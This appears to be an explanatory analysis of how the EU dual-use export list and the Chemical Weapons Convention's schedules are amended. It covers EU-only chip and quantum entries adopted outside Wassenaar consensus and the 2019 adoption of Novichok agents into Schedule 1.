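Commitments under a regime normally come from its decisions, but Article 17(1) mentions only the commitments, so its wording permits the Commission's interpretation. The interpretation is still strained, because a promise that Russia and others never accepted looks more like an agreement among the EU states than a commitment under the Arrangement. Cyprus had to accept the promise without being a Wassenaar member.

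The Commission sent its documents to Parliament and the Council on 5 June 2025, consulted national experts on 12 June and adopted the act on 8 September. Parliament and the Council then had two months to object. Holland High Tech (2025), a Dutch technology-sector organisation, cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that the Commission had not acted without international consensus since the invasion.

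The new entries are EU-only, meaning that they are on the EU dual-use list but the Wassenaar states did not adopt them by consensus. Their numbers are in a 500 series, such as 3A501 for chips and other electronic components, so exporters can see where they came from. They cover quantum computers and their cryogenic cooling systems, advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, high-temperature coatings, 3D printers and machines that make peptides (short chains of amino acids). According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025), the regimes could not agree unanimously on the risks these entries address, but the EU states did.

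Britain followed a month later. Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025), a law firm briefing, reports that similar 500-series entries were to apply there from 16 December 2025 and keep the EU and UK lists broadly aligned.

On 15 April 2026, the member states told the Commission they had accepted a second set of commitments. The resulting act, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288, also contains the relaxed limits the regimes had agreed on. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide for exporters from a trade-software company, gives the regulation's announcement and publication dates.

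| Step | First EU-only entries | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Member states report their commitments | 23 May 2025 | 15 April 2026 |
| Commission adopts or announces the act | 8 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Publication in the Official Journal | 14 November 2025 | 19 November 2026 |
| Entry into force | 15 November 2025 | 20 November 2026 |
| Days from commitment to force | 176 | 219 |

These intervals leave out the time governments spent agreeing on the commitments. The first set took effect almost 22 months after the White Paper proposed it.

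The Brussels Times reported the second set as commitments that member states had accepted "within the Wassenaar Arrangement". National Law Review more clearly describes them as outside the regimes' consensus decisions, because the states involved are members but the Arrangement as a whole did not adopt them.

Parliament and the Council gave the Commission this power for five years from September 2021. In its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (July 2026), the Commission counted seven uses of the power and argued for extending it by another five years. Six of the seven acts amended the control list, and only the 2025 act added items the regimes had not approved.

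### The limits on chips

The 2025 entry covers integrated circuits with a Total Processing Performance of at least 6,000. This metric measures a chip's peak computing power, giving more weight to operations on longer numbers. The older Wassenaar metric, Adjusted Peak Performance, rates a whole computer.

Buyers can get around a limit on single chips by using more chips that fall below it. A buyer who wants a combined peak performance of 12,000 would need a licence for two chips rated at 6,000 each, but not for four rated at 3,000. Grid computing had undermined the old limit on computers in much the same way.

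The 2026 act narrows the gap by adding a control parameter for chips with a performance of at least 1,600 but below 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92. Density is the performance figure divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only logic circuits made with non-planar transistors, a design that advanced factories use to fit more transistors into the same space.

A chip rated at 3,000 meets the density threshold of 5.92 if its area is about 507 square millimetres or less. At 400 square millimetres, its density is 7.5 and the entry covers it. At 600 square millimetres, its density is 5 and the exporter needs no licence under this entry. The rule therefore covers chips made with advanced processes, which are the ones a buyer could most efficiently combine in large numbers.

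A note limits the new band to chips designed for data centres, presumably to keep consumer products out. That makes the entry less objective than a purely numerical limit, since of two chips with identical performance and area, one may be controlled and the other not. The entry also covers computers and electronic assemblies that contain the controlled chips.

The second set covers much more than chips. It adds equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns, and tools for cleaning single silicon wafers. It also adds software libraries for countering roadside bombs and printers for explosive and propellant devices. It loosens one control by removing the general entry for technology to develop, produce or use quantum computers, but it still controls the computers themselves and the technology for several key components. The EU could correct its own text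 after a year without asking the 42 Wassenaar states.

### What the workaround gains and loses

The main argument for the EU-only entries is that without them the EU would have had either no common control or a patchwork of national ones. Before 2025, a Dutch or Spanish exporter might need a licence for a product that a competitor elsewhere in the Union could export without one. A single public entry removes that difference and also protects small groups of states from outside pressure. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), which reports on a European Parliament research briefing, gives the example of ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. After the Netherlands had cooperated with Washington on controls, the United States unilaterally extended its own rules in October 2023 to two older generations of the company's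 equipment.

National controls still vary across the EU, however. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that Spain, the Netherlands and Finland still had national lists in the compilation of July 2026. Governments keep adding items faster than the EU can agree on them, or for reasons that other member states do not share.

The workaround also applies in fewer countries than a Wassenaar entry would. India, South Africa, Mexico and Türkiye are all participating states, but the EU's act does not oblige them to control the new items. This matters especially for Russia, because the briefing that WorldECR describes lists Türkiye, along with China, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates, among the places through which Western components reach the Russian arms industry. Countries outside both bodies sometimes adopt the EU list, so the entries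 may spread, though no one has promised that they will.

Controls adopted outside the Arrangement also reduce information sharing. Wassenaar members have to tell one another about refused sales only when the items are on the Arrangement's lists. If Germany refuses to license a chip under an EU-only entry, the Arrangement does not require it to tell India or South Korea, which may receive the same order the next week. The EU states share refusals among themselves, but a buyer looking for another supplier will probably look outside the EU too.

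Russia, the objecting state, has accepted no duty to control its own exports of quantum or chip technology, and it has less reason to negotiate over entries that others will adopt without it. It has not gained much from its objection either. Sanctions forbid EU companies to sell it the new items, as they would have after a decision in Vienna. Its veto mainly protects its access to suppliers in states that control only the items on the common list.

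A workaround may also make bargaining easier, because a state that withholds consent to extract a concession has less leverage when the others can adopt the control without its agreement. Members with honest objections lose leverage too. If the sponsors can adopt controls among themselves, they have less reason to accept India's or Mexico's suggested wording, and entries may come to reflect the interests of a smaller group.

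The regimes' controls do not single out countries, and SIPRI warns that the spread of controls aimed at particular states could undermine support for export controls in general. China and several developing countries already complain at the United Nations that the regimes restrict peaceful trade. The EU-only entries apply to exports to any country, although a standing authorisation may ease trade with close partners such as Japan and the United States.

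Some American commentators have proposed going further and founding a new regime without Russia. Brockmann and Héau found no substantial alternative in sight at the end of 2023, and SIPRI's 2025 review, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, reports no significant efforts to dismantle the existing bodies. Governments have instead kept sending experts to Vienna and legislated separately on items that fail to win consensus there.

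The next Plenary, chaired by South Korea, is due in Vienna in December 2026. If the Plenary adopted any of the items now in the 500 series, the EU could move them to the ordinary part of its list, and the other participating states would also be committed to controlling them.

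## How the Chemical Weapons Convention changes its annexes without ratification

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains an ordinary procedure for amending the treaty's articles and a simplified procedure for changing its annexes. Under the ordinary procedure, a single party can block a change, just as a single Wassenaar member can block any change to the common lists. A party that objects to a new entry in the Schedules under the simplified procedure only sends the decision to the Conference of the States Parties, which can outvote it.

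### Amending the articles

Any party can propose an amendment by sending the text to the Director-General, who circulates it. Under *Article XV Amendments*, reproduced on a US government website, only a special meeting, the Amendment Conference, may consider the proposal. The meeting takes place if at least a third of the parties, currently 65 of 193, tell the Director-General within 30 days that they support further consideration. It is normally held directly after a regular session of the Conference, and always at least 60 days after the proposal is circulated.

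The amendment passes if more than half of all parties, currently at least 97, vote for it and none votes against it. Every state that voted for it must then ratify or accept it, which in many countries means putting it to parliament. Thirty days after the last of these states formally deposits its ratification or acceptance, the amendment binds all parties, including those that abstained or stayed away.

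So any state can stop an amendment by voting against it, and any supporter can stop it afterwards by failing to ratify. Because an amendment with 150 yes votes needs 150 ratifications and one with 97 needs only 97, a supporter with a slow or hostile parliament might do more for the amendment by abstaining. De Guttry (1991), commenting in *The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* on a draft with the same voting rule, concluded that these individual vetoes made the text virtually impossible to amend. He noted that other disarmament treaties usually let two-thirds of those voting adopt an amendment.

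### The simplified procedure

Changes to the annexes follow a different course.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Any party sends the text and supporting information to the Director-General | No limit |
| Evaluation | The Director-General assesses all possible consequences for the Convention | 60 days from receipt |
| Recommendation | The Executive Council recommends adoption or rejection, with reasons | 90 days from receipt |
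| Silence period | Any party may object to the recommendation | 90 days from receipt |
| Decision, if a party objects | The Conference decides as a matter of substance | Its next session |
| Entry into force | The change binds all parties | 180 days after the Director-General notifies approval |

The Director-General must pass the proposal on promptly, so the Council's 90 days start soon after the Director-General's 60. This leaves the Council about a month to consider the evaluation. Any party may send in further information. Once the Council issues its recommendation, parties must acknowledge it within 10 days, presumably to establish when the silence period begins.

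The simplified procedure replaces ratification with a silence period. A government that does nothing during that period has accepted the change, and the treaty requires no minister's signature or parliamentary vote. Under the ordinary procedure, a government can block an amendment it voted for by never ratifying it.

The change then binds every party, and Article XV has no provision for opting out. De Guttry considered this a departure from the classical principle that a treaty may change only with the consent of all its parties, though he thought the right to withdraw partly made up for it. That right is narrow, because a party must give 90 days' notice and explain which extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

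Article XV also contains no rule for a Council that cannot find a two-thirds majority either for adopting a proposal or for rejecting it.

### What one objection does

If a party objects within the 90 days, the Council's recommendation no longer takes effect automatically, and the proposal goes to the next session of the Conference. The Conference seeks consensus and, if that fails, can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. The objecting state has one vote like any other, so it needs allies to block the change. Together they must cast more than a third of the votes, which is 65 if all 193 parties vote.

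An objector can delay a change by many months, because regular sessions are a year apart, and can use that time to look for allies or bargain over the text. Article XV refers to the "next session", not the next regular one, so a special session could presumably decide sooner.

If the Council recommends rejecting a proposal, the proposal fails unless a party objects within 90 days. A single objection sends it to the Conference, as it does when the Council recommends adoption. The Council therefore cannot adopt or reject a change on its own if any party objects.

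The Conference also decides whether a proposal qualifies for the simplified procedure. This decision can matter more than the proposal's merits, because a proposal that does not qualify must go through the ordinary procedure, where one negative vote defeats it. Two-thirds of the states voting can therefore decide which changes they may adopt over the objections of the rest.

### What counts as administrative or technical

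Under paragraph 4 of the article, a change to an annex qualifies if it relates "only to matters of an administrative or technical nature". The paragraph does not define these words. The word "only" should exclude a change that is partly technical and partly a policy choice, but almost any change to a rule on inspections has some effect on policy. In practice, the parties decide case by case whether a change qualifies. The Council must consider this before making a recommendation, and the Conference considers it again if anyone objects.

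The negotiators did not leave everything to that judgement. They excluded three sets of provisions, which the parties can change only by ordinary amendment:

- Part X of the Verification Annex, which contains the rules for challenge inspections;
- the definitions in Part I of that annex which concern only challenge inspections, such as those for the boundary around a site;
- Sections A and C of the Confidentiality Annex, which cover the general handling of confidential information and the protection of sensitive installations during inspections.

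Challenge inspections can extend to military sites, and the exclusions prevent other states from changing the terms of those inspections over the objection of a government that agreed to them.

All changes to the Annex on Chemicals, by contrast, take the simplified route, whatever their nature. An objector can argue that a chemical does not belong in a Schedule, but cannot gain a veto by arguing that the listing is political. One reason for the rule is speed, since de Guttry thought that without constant updating the Convention would develop gaps that defeated its purpose. Another is that, under the general-purpose criterion, listing a chemical does not change what the Convention bans. Negotiators noted this in the draft that became the treaty, the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992). A new entry only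 adds declaration and inspection duties, which are easier to accept without ratification than a new prohibition.

### The guidelines for the Schedules

The *Annex on Chemicals* begins with guidelines for deciding which Schedule, if any, a chemical belongs in. Since these guidelines are part of the annex, the parties can change them by the simplified procedure too.

| Consideration | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
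|---|---|---|---|
| History | Someone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a chemical weapon | Not mentioned | Someone has produced, stockpiled or used it as a chemical weapon |
| Risk to the Convention | High | Significant | A risk |
| Toxicity and other properties | Would enable its use as a weapon | Could enable it | Might enable it |
| Role in making other chemicals | Precursor in the last single stage of making a Schedule 1 toxic chemical | Precursor in a final-stage reaction, or important in producing a chemical in Schedule 1 or Schedule 2, part A | Important in producing a chemical in Schedule 1 or Schedule 2, part B |
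| Permitted uses | Little or none | Not produced in large commercial quantities | May be produced in large commercial quantities |

A chemical can also qualify for Schedule 1 if its structure closely resembles that of a listed toxic chemical and it has, or is likely to have, comparable properties. States can therefore list a relative of a known nerve agent before anyone has made a weapon from it.

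States must take the guidelines "into account", so a chemical need not meet all of them. Phosgene, for example, killed many soldiers in the First World War, which would count towards Schedule 1, but it is in Schedule 3 because industry makes large quantities of it for plastics and other products. Saxitoxin, a poison that accumulates in shellfish, is in Schedule 1 even though laboratories need it to test seafood.

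Unlike many Wassenaar entries, the guidelines contain no numbers. States have to judge whether a compound's toxicity "could" or "might" enable its use as a weapon, because a chemist cannot measure this. They can disagree, sincerely or not. In 2019, several states questioned whether one family of chemicals in a Russian proposal met the criteria for Schedule 1.

### Two decisions by vote

Richard Guthrie, who follows the meetings in The Hague for a network of non-governmental groups, described the voting rule in use in the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019). The dispute was over the OPCW's 2020 budget, which included money for a new team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. On 27 November, Russia and China spoke forcefully against the draft, and Russia proposed a pause for more consultations. The United States replied that the objectors did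 not want the team to work, and called for a roll-call vote.

The rules then required a 24-hour delay, during which the chair had to try to bring about consensus. De Guttry had welcomed this limit when it was still a draft, because it leaves time for compromise without letting negotiations drag on. The delay did not produce consensus, and on Thursday afternoon the Conference adopted the budget by 106 votes to 19, with Russia, China, Iran, Syria, Cuba and Venezuela among those opposed.

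Only votes for and against count towards the two-thirds majority, so 84 of the 125 votes cast would have passed the budget. With 106 states in favour, opponents would have needed 54 votes to block it. The other 68 parties abstained or did not vote.

The team came from an earlier and more disputed vote. In June 2018, Britain proposed that the OPCW should say who had carried out chemical attacks. Arab News' *UK moves to bolster powers of chemical weapons body* describes a proposal for the Director-General to establish a body to help attribute attacks anywhere in the world. Some states opposed the plan, so its supporters put it to a vote at a special session of the Conference, where it passed on 27 June.

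The 2018 decision did not alter the Convention or its annexes. Its supporters relied on the Conference's power to take decisions on any matter within the scope of the treaty. Nigeria said at the 2019 session that it would have been better to use the amendment provisions of Article XV. Under the ordinary amendment procedure, Syria or Russia could have defeated the plan with a single vote against it. The dispute was therefore about whether the existing text already allowed the OPCW to name perpetrators, or whether this was a new power that required an amendment.

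### Whether votes cost legitimacy

China, Iran, Russia and Syria opposed the 2018 decision at the 2019 session, and some speakers argued that it was illegitimate because states had not reached it by consensus. They also warned that such decisions could weaken arms control in the long term. This worry has some basis because the OPCW depends on governments to declare their chemicals honestly and let inspectors in, and an outvoted government may cooperate less willingly. Pakistan complained that the decision had upset the balance between the Secretariat and the bodies where states make decisions.

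Later events partly support the critics. The parties could not agree on a final report at their five-yearly Review Conference in November 2018, mainly because they disagreed about attribution. They also failed to reach consensus on the budgets for 2019 and 2020.

Western states replied that the Convention provides for votes, so a decision taken under its rules is legitimate. Every party accepted the two-thirds rule when it joined. Supporters of the decision added that leaving the use of banned weapons unanswered would also damage arms control. In his closing reflections, Guthrie argued that a state breaking the treaty will never join a consensus to act against the breach, so members who insist on consensus give up enforcing the ban.

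Guthrie's argument is strong for decisions about violations but weaker for updates to a list, which need not involve a breach by any party. The case for outvoting a minority on an update rests on the harm that an outdated list would do while the majority waits for the minority to agree. The critics' prediction did not hold for lists in 2019 either. On the same Wednesday that the budget stalled, the Conference adopted by consensus two proposals to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1. Guthrie thought few people would have predicted this a year before. The possibility of a vote may have helped, since states that expect to lose one have a reason to settle. Russia also had its own reason to agree, because one of the two proposals was Russian.

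### How the rule took shape

The great powers had split along similar lines over voting before the treaty existed. When negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva discussed the Executive Council, the Soviet Union strongly preferred consensus, while the United States and other Western countries wanted majority voting. De Guttry described the emerging solution, to seek consensus for a fixed number of hours and then vote, as an acceptable compromise.

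The negotiators handled the amendments article and the method for revising the Schedules separately. According to papers of the Conference on Disarmament, the Dutch diplomat Arend Meerburg led the consultations on the Schedules and their guidelines. In the draft of August 1991, the simplified procedure applied only to the Schedules and guidelines. It was unclear whether a single party could propose a change, and de Guttry argued that it should be able to. The draft left blank the number of objections that would send a proposal to the Conference. An approved change would take effect after 60 days.

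By June 1992, the text was almost the same as the present one. Any party could propose a change, and the procedure also covered administrative and technical provisions in the other annexes, apart from the excluded ones. The drafters had set the number of objections required, previously left blank, at one. They had also tripled the waiting period to 180 days.

Requiring more objections would have let a change pass without debate in the Conference even if a few states objected. Requiring only one protects small states, which might struggle to find partners within 90 days. The negotiators could set the number this low because an objection leads to a vote.

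### Saxitoxin, 1999

The parties used the simplified procedure twice before 2019, both times to relax a rule in the Verification Annex. The first change concerned saxitoxin, a toxin that certain marine algae produce and shellfish accumulate. It can kill people who eat the shellfish and has no specific antidote, so more than 30 countries tested shellfish for such toxins in the late 1990s. The only internationally accepted test used mice, and laboratories needed small amounts of pure saxitoxin to calibrate it.

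Because saxitoxin is in Schedule 1, a party had to notify the OPCW 30 days before sending any to another country. Deliveries that had taken days could then take six to eight weeks. Nobody can predict a red tide, so a laboratory that ran short during one could not wait that long.

The OPCW invited scientists to The Hague in September 1998 to explain their needs. A group of them signed a statement that the notice period put lives at risk, and suggested that shipments of less than 5 milligrams would meet urgent needs. According to the OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998), one supplier shipped the saxitoxin standard in units of 360 micrograms, so the suggested limit would have allowed about 13 units per shipment.

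The parties adopted nearly the same figure. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's *Change to Section B of Part VI of The Annex on Implementation*, the new paragraph, 5 bis, covers transfers of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes. Senders must still notify the OPCW of these transfers, but no longer have to do so 30 days ahead. The change took effect on 31 October 1999, 13 months after the seminar.

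National law did not change as quickly. Finland was the first party to report that it had amended its legislation, and it timed the new rules to start on the same day. The OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000) shows that other states were still working on theirs the following January. As with the Wassenaar lists, governments have to rewrite their domestic rules, and the 180 days give them time to do it.

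### The Rabta factory, 2005

The other change was more political. Libya joined the Convention in February 2004 and declared a former chemical weapons factory at Rabta, which it wanted to turn into a plant for vaccines and medicines against HIV/AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis. The Verification Annex allowed such conversions in exceptional cases, but only if they were complete by 29 April 2003. Libya had joined about nine months after that deadline, so it could not convert the factory under the existing text.

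On 16 July 2004, Libya and twelve co-sponsors, including the United States, Britain, Italy and several African states, proposed a new paragraph. According to a US cable that Scoop published, most Council delegations had already thought a technical change was reasonable but wanted more time to consider it. France and Germany disagreed. Germany said informally that it would prefer to see the Rabta factory destroyed, and one of its delegates admitted that past illegal transfers of equipment to Libya made the factory awkward for German politicians.

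A leaked cable from the US delegation, published by Scoop as *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC): Rabta Conversion*, describes how officials settled whether the change was technical. Some delegations doubted that it could honestly be called that. Five days after Libya's submission, the OPCW's legal adviser, Santiago Oñate, told an American diplomat that the Secretariat already considered the change technical and that his job was to make the legal case. The Americans expected his paper to reassure governments that lacked the staff or interest to analyse the question themselves. The cable gives only the American account, but it suggests that the Director-General's evaluation, which looks like a neutral step in the treaty, can also be used to build support.

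Both positions on the word "technical" were defensible. The proposal moved a deadline without changing the conditions for conversion or the inspections, and OPCW (2004) stressed that it did not alter the articles. But it also let new members keep factories they would otherwise have had to destroy, which is a policy choice. The OPCW defended the change as an incentive for other states to join, which is a political aim.

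The Council recommended the change on 14 October, exactly 90 days after Libya submitted it. Javits, the US ambassador, reported to Washington in *Approval of Technical Change to Allow Conversion of Rabta Facility* that the decision was unanimous, so France and Germany did not vote against the change despite their doubts. It took effect on 31 January 2005, according to the United Nations' *Addenda to Statements of Treaties and International Agreements*. That was too soon for the usual 180-day wait to have followed the silence period, so the Council must have recommended a shorter wait, as Article XV allows.

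The new paragraph, 72 bis, applies to any state that joins after the original deadline and does not mention Libya (OPCW, 2005). It gives such a state six years from joining to finish a conversion. The Conference must still approve each factory separately, and inspectors visit it during the work and for ten years afterwards.

Neither change appears to have met a formal objection, so the route through the Conference remained untested until the Novichok proposals.

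## Adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1

On 27 November 2019, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added four entries to Schedule 1, the first new chemicals on any of the Schedules since the treaty entered into force. The additions include Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. After a Novichok attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, which Britain blamed on Russia, three of Britain's allies jointly proposed additions to the list, and Russia proposed its own. Both proposals met objections, which the changes of 1999 and 2005 had apparently avoided, so the Conference of the States Parties had to decide.

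| Step | US, Canadian and Dutch proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Content | Two families of chemicals | Five groups of chemicals |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Executive Council | 14 January 2019: recommended adoption | 25 February 2019: voted down a draft recommending adoption |
| Objection | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
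| Conference | 27 November 2019: adopted | 27 November 2019: adopted in revised form |

### Why nobody had listed them

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the Soviet programme, began describing the agents publicly in the 1990s and published a book about them in 2008. Kelle also cites a 1995 report by the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, on Russian chemical disarmament. The agents had also appeared in handbooks and scientific papers before the Salisbury attack.

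None of this could start the simplified procedure, because only a party can propose a change, and for 21 years no party did. A government proposing one would have had to argue that somebody had developed these chemicals as weapons, or that they closely resembled agents already on the list. Russia had not declared a programme to develop them, so the first argument would have amounted to an accusation against Russia.

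The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board discussed the claims in April 2011. In its report for the 2013 Review Conference, it wrote that it had too little information to comment on whether Novichoks existed or what their properties were. The Board bases its advice on evidence that others can check, but it had only one former insider's account and publications that mostly drew on that account.

Governments may also have been reluctant to list the agents because they wanted to keep them secret. An entry in the Schedules has to identify the chemicals it covers, so listing a little-known agent tells the public what it is. British officials raised this worry after the attack. Leaving the agents off the list also had limited consequences, because the general-purpose criterion already banned them as weapons.

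### From Salisbury to the first proposal

The Salisbury attack on 4 March 2018 targeted Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia. Nine days later, Britain told the Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, either deliberately or by losing control of its own materials. It also accused Russia of failing for years to declare weapons programmes that dated from the 1970s. Russia called the accusations unfounded and suggested that Britain use the Convention's clarification procedure, in which one party formally asks another to explain a matter in doubt. Britain instead asked the OPCW to send a team.

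The team took its own samples, and several laboratories independently confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The OPCW's published summary described it only as a toxic chemical and did not use the word "Novichok". According to Kelle, the word does not appear in the amended annex or the OPCW's related technical documents either. It is still used in the scientific literature and in some governments' statements.

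On 4 April, Guatemala raised the idea of changing the list when it asked the Council whether the attack should lead parties to use Article XV. Two weeks later, Russia recommended that the Director-General prepare a draft decision on changing the Schedules. Kelle points out that neither government seems to have realised that a party had to submit a formal proposal first. In May, Russia sent the Secretariat more than 300 pages on several hundred compounds from the scientific literature.

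The Director-General also asked the Scientific Advisory Board for advice on new types of nerve agent. On 30 June, before the Board had answered, two people in the nearby town of Amesbury came into contact with the same chemical, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, later died. The Board reported on 3 July. It said it still lacked information, but advised states to consider whether the new agents and their precursors belonged in the Schedules. It also recommended giving the Secretariat and the OPCW's laboratories the reference data they needed to recognise such agents. Since the Board's earlier report, laboratories had analysed a real sample, so it no longer had to depend on published claims.

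On 16 October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted their proposal, which covered the agent used in Salisbury and Amesbury and the two families of chemicals most closely related to it. Britain was not a sponsor, but Stewart (2019), in *Statement by Nicola Stewart*, told the Council on behalf of the British delegation that the proposal was a direct response to the events there.

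### Russia stands aside

The Council considered the three countries' proposal on 14 January 2019 and recommended it by consensus. Russia let the decision pass without a vote but put on record that it did not support the text. The Moscow Times' *Chemical Weapons Agency Agrees to Ban Soviet-Era Nerve Agents* quotes a tweet by Canada's ambassador, Sabine Nölke, saying that Russia "dissociated itself from consensus but did not break". According to TASS's *Russia refuses to associate itself with OPCW's decision on Novichok agents*, the Russian mission said it had made serious criticisms of the proposal.

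Russia lost little by dissociating itself. It could not have stopped the recommendation alone, since that needed votes from only 28 of the Council's 41 members, and like every other party it could still object during the silence period.

At the meeting, Russia's ambassador presented his country as the initiator of the work on the Schedules and regretted that its material from May had been "left hanging" (Shulgin, 2019, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin*). He argued that the three countries had narrowed the task to two families although the scientific literature described many more, including chemicals that Western countries had researched and patented. He considered such a limited proposal "politically motivated", given Theresa May's accusations against Russia.

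He also raised two procedural complaints. Russia had sent additional information on the proposal, as Article XV allows any party to do, and he said the Secretariat had ignored it in its evaluation. Russia had also asked the Council to consider the two proposals as a "bundle", and he said officials had refused because of formalities. Article XV does set separate deadlines for each proposal. The Council's 90 days for the first ended on the day it met, and the Director-General's evaluation of the second was not due for another two weeks.

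Shulgin's scientific objection was to how the families were defined. The sponsors had illustrated each family with an example from its outer edge, and he argued that one of these molecules was far too large to resemble any known nerve agent and might not exist. He asked what research showed that it was toxic, and complained that the Secretariat planned to obtain a registry number for a substance that nobody had made.

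The sponsors could answer that a family entry is meant to cover compounds nobody has made yet, and that the Schedule 1 guidelines accept close resemblance to a listed agent as a reason to list a chemical. But the further a family extends beyond the compounds chemists have tested, the weaker the evidence that every member is dangerous. How far it should extend depends on chemistry and on how much a government fears that a weapons maker will look for compounds the entry leaves out.

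Stewart noted that the first two groups in Russia's own proposal, by contrast, covered a small subset of the chemicals in the joint proposal. In her view, adopting them alone would have created loopholes by leaving out close and highly toxic relatives of the Salisbury agent.

### The fifth group

Later OPCW documents date Russia's proposal to 29 November 2018, and the Secretariat received it the next day. In February 2019 the Director-General, Fernando Arias, told the Council that the additions would not require many more inspections and that the organisation could meet any extra cost from existing resources (OPCW, *Opening Remarks of the Director-General*, 2019).

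The Secretariat's scientists found that the fifth group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and Britain separately reached the same conclusion. Stewart's statement does not include the toxicity data or other findings behind this conclusion, so outsiders cannot tell from it which criteria the group failed. She said that the group had no connection with the Salisbury agent, although some public commentary had called its members Novichoks. She accepted the third group and the fourth, which she described as entirely unrelated to the attack.

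She argued that the fifth group should be excluded because the Convention's negotiators had agreed the guidelines by consensus and chemical companies depend on governments to apply them consistently. If states settled a political dispute by adding chemicals that failed the criteria, companies could not predict what they might have to declare next. She also objected to the way Russia had presented its case. Britain had tried to keep knowledge of the agents from terrorists and other non-state groups, and Russia's unprotected papers spread it.

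Britain would not support the draft while it included the fifth group, and it wanted some changes to the preamble. But it thought consensus on the other four groups should be "fully achievable" if Russia was willing to explore it. Russia put all five groups to the vote as a package on 25 February 2019 and lost.

### What the failed vote meant

*UK, US join countries opposing Russia's plan to expand ban* (2019), by the Iranian news agency Young Journalists Club, reports a vote of 20 to 9 against the proposal. Ten other members apparently abstained. The OPCW's public documents on the meeting do not confirm these figures. If they are right, the result was ambiguous, because neither side had the 28 votes needed to recommend adopting or rejecting the proposal.

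Article XV has no rule for this deadlock. The next day, the Secretariat treated the vote as a recommendation to reject Russia's proposal and sent all parties a note that started the 90-day silence period. The proposal would fail unless a party objected in that time.

Russia protested in a diplomatic note of 27 March, reproduced in the Russian Federation's *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2019). Its lawyers argued that the Council had only declined to recommend adoption, that a recommendation to reject would have required a separate document, and that the Secretariat had no authority to interpret the Council's decisions. On this view, the silence period had never begun and the Council had failed to perform its task.

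The argument follows the wording of the article closely, since the article mentions only recommendations to adopt or to reject. But accepting the argument would have been awkward for Russia. The Conference takes up a proposal only after a party has objected to a recommendation, so without a recommendation the proposal would have stayed in the Council until members voted again. Under the Secretariat's reading, it could reach the Conference.

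Burundi used that route on 9 April, when it objected to the rejection. This spared Russia from objecting to a recommendation that it said did not exist, although no public document shows that the two governments coordinated. The Conference's eventual decision also avoided the legal question. In OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the Conference recalled that the "outcome" of the Council's meeting had been communicated to the parties and that one of them had objected to the note, but it did not state that the Council had recommended rejection. The gap in Article XV therefore remains and could affect another proposal.

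### Two objections and one gavel

Russia objected to the joint proposal on the same day that Burundi acted, shortly before the silence period ended. The Canadian foreign ministry said it was "very alarmed by this Russian obstruction", Sanders-Zakre reported for the Arms Control Association. Russia suggested that the Conference consider both proposals "as a package", as it had asked in January without success. By objecting, Russia could bring both proposals before the Conference at the same session.

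An objection could do little else to obstruct the joint proposal. The Conference could adopt it by two-thirds of those voting, and the countries closest to Russia did not have enough votes to block it. In the budget vote that November, only 19 of the 125 states voting sided with Russia. Support on the Schedules might have differed, but Russia would have needed many more allies. Its own proposal was more likely to fail, because it needed votes from states that had opposed it in the Council. Russia therefore had more to gain from a settlement than its opponents did.

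The four governments exchanged notes and held consultations over the summer, with the Secretariat taking part. In August, the US government asked American companies whether the proposed additions would affect their legitimate commercial work. On 24 September, Russia submitted a revised text that dropped the fifth group, and Britain and the United States reacted favourably in public. Three days later, Russia circulated a consolidated list that would have merged the two proposals into a single amendment, but the governments could not agree on one.

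The two proposals remained separate, but the Conference adopted them together. Guthrie's daily reports for the CWC Coalition record that many delegations spoke in favour of both during the opening debate, some suggested a single decision, and none openly opposed either. On 27 November, the chair invited comments and nobody asked to speak. He brought down the gavel once for both proposals, and delegates applauded.

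Nobody took the floor, so states said little about the vote they had avoided. Guthrie thought the applause might have been a release of tension. The speeches after the budget vote a day later are more informative. Eleven delegations explained their positions, and most of them, having opposed the budget or abstained, called for a return to consensus. Arias had told the Council in February that the spirit of consensus had eroded steadily over the previous years. The decision on the Schedules let governments on both sides show that consensus could still work, without the majority giving up anything it wanted.

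### What each side gained

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands got both of the chemical families they had proposed added to Schedule 1, and Russia accepted the same duties as everyone else to declare the chemicals and admit inspectors. Because states made the decision by consensus, Russia could not later call the entries illegitimate, as it did with the 2018 decision on identifying attackers. The sponsors also kept their preamble. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) mentions Salisbury, Amesbury and the loss of life there, and relies on the OPCW's visits to Britain, a reference Shulgin had objected to in January.

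But the text names no suspect and calls the attack an "incident". It confirms what the chemical was and that someone used it, and Russia could accept both points without admitting responsibility.

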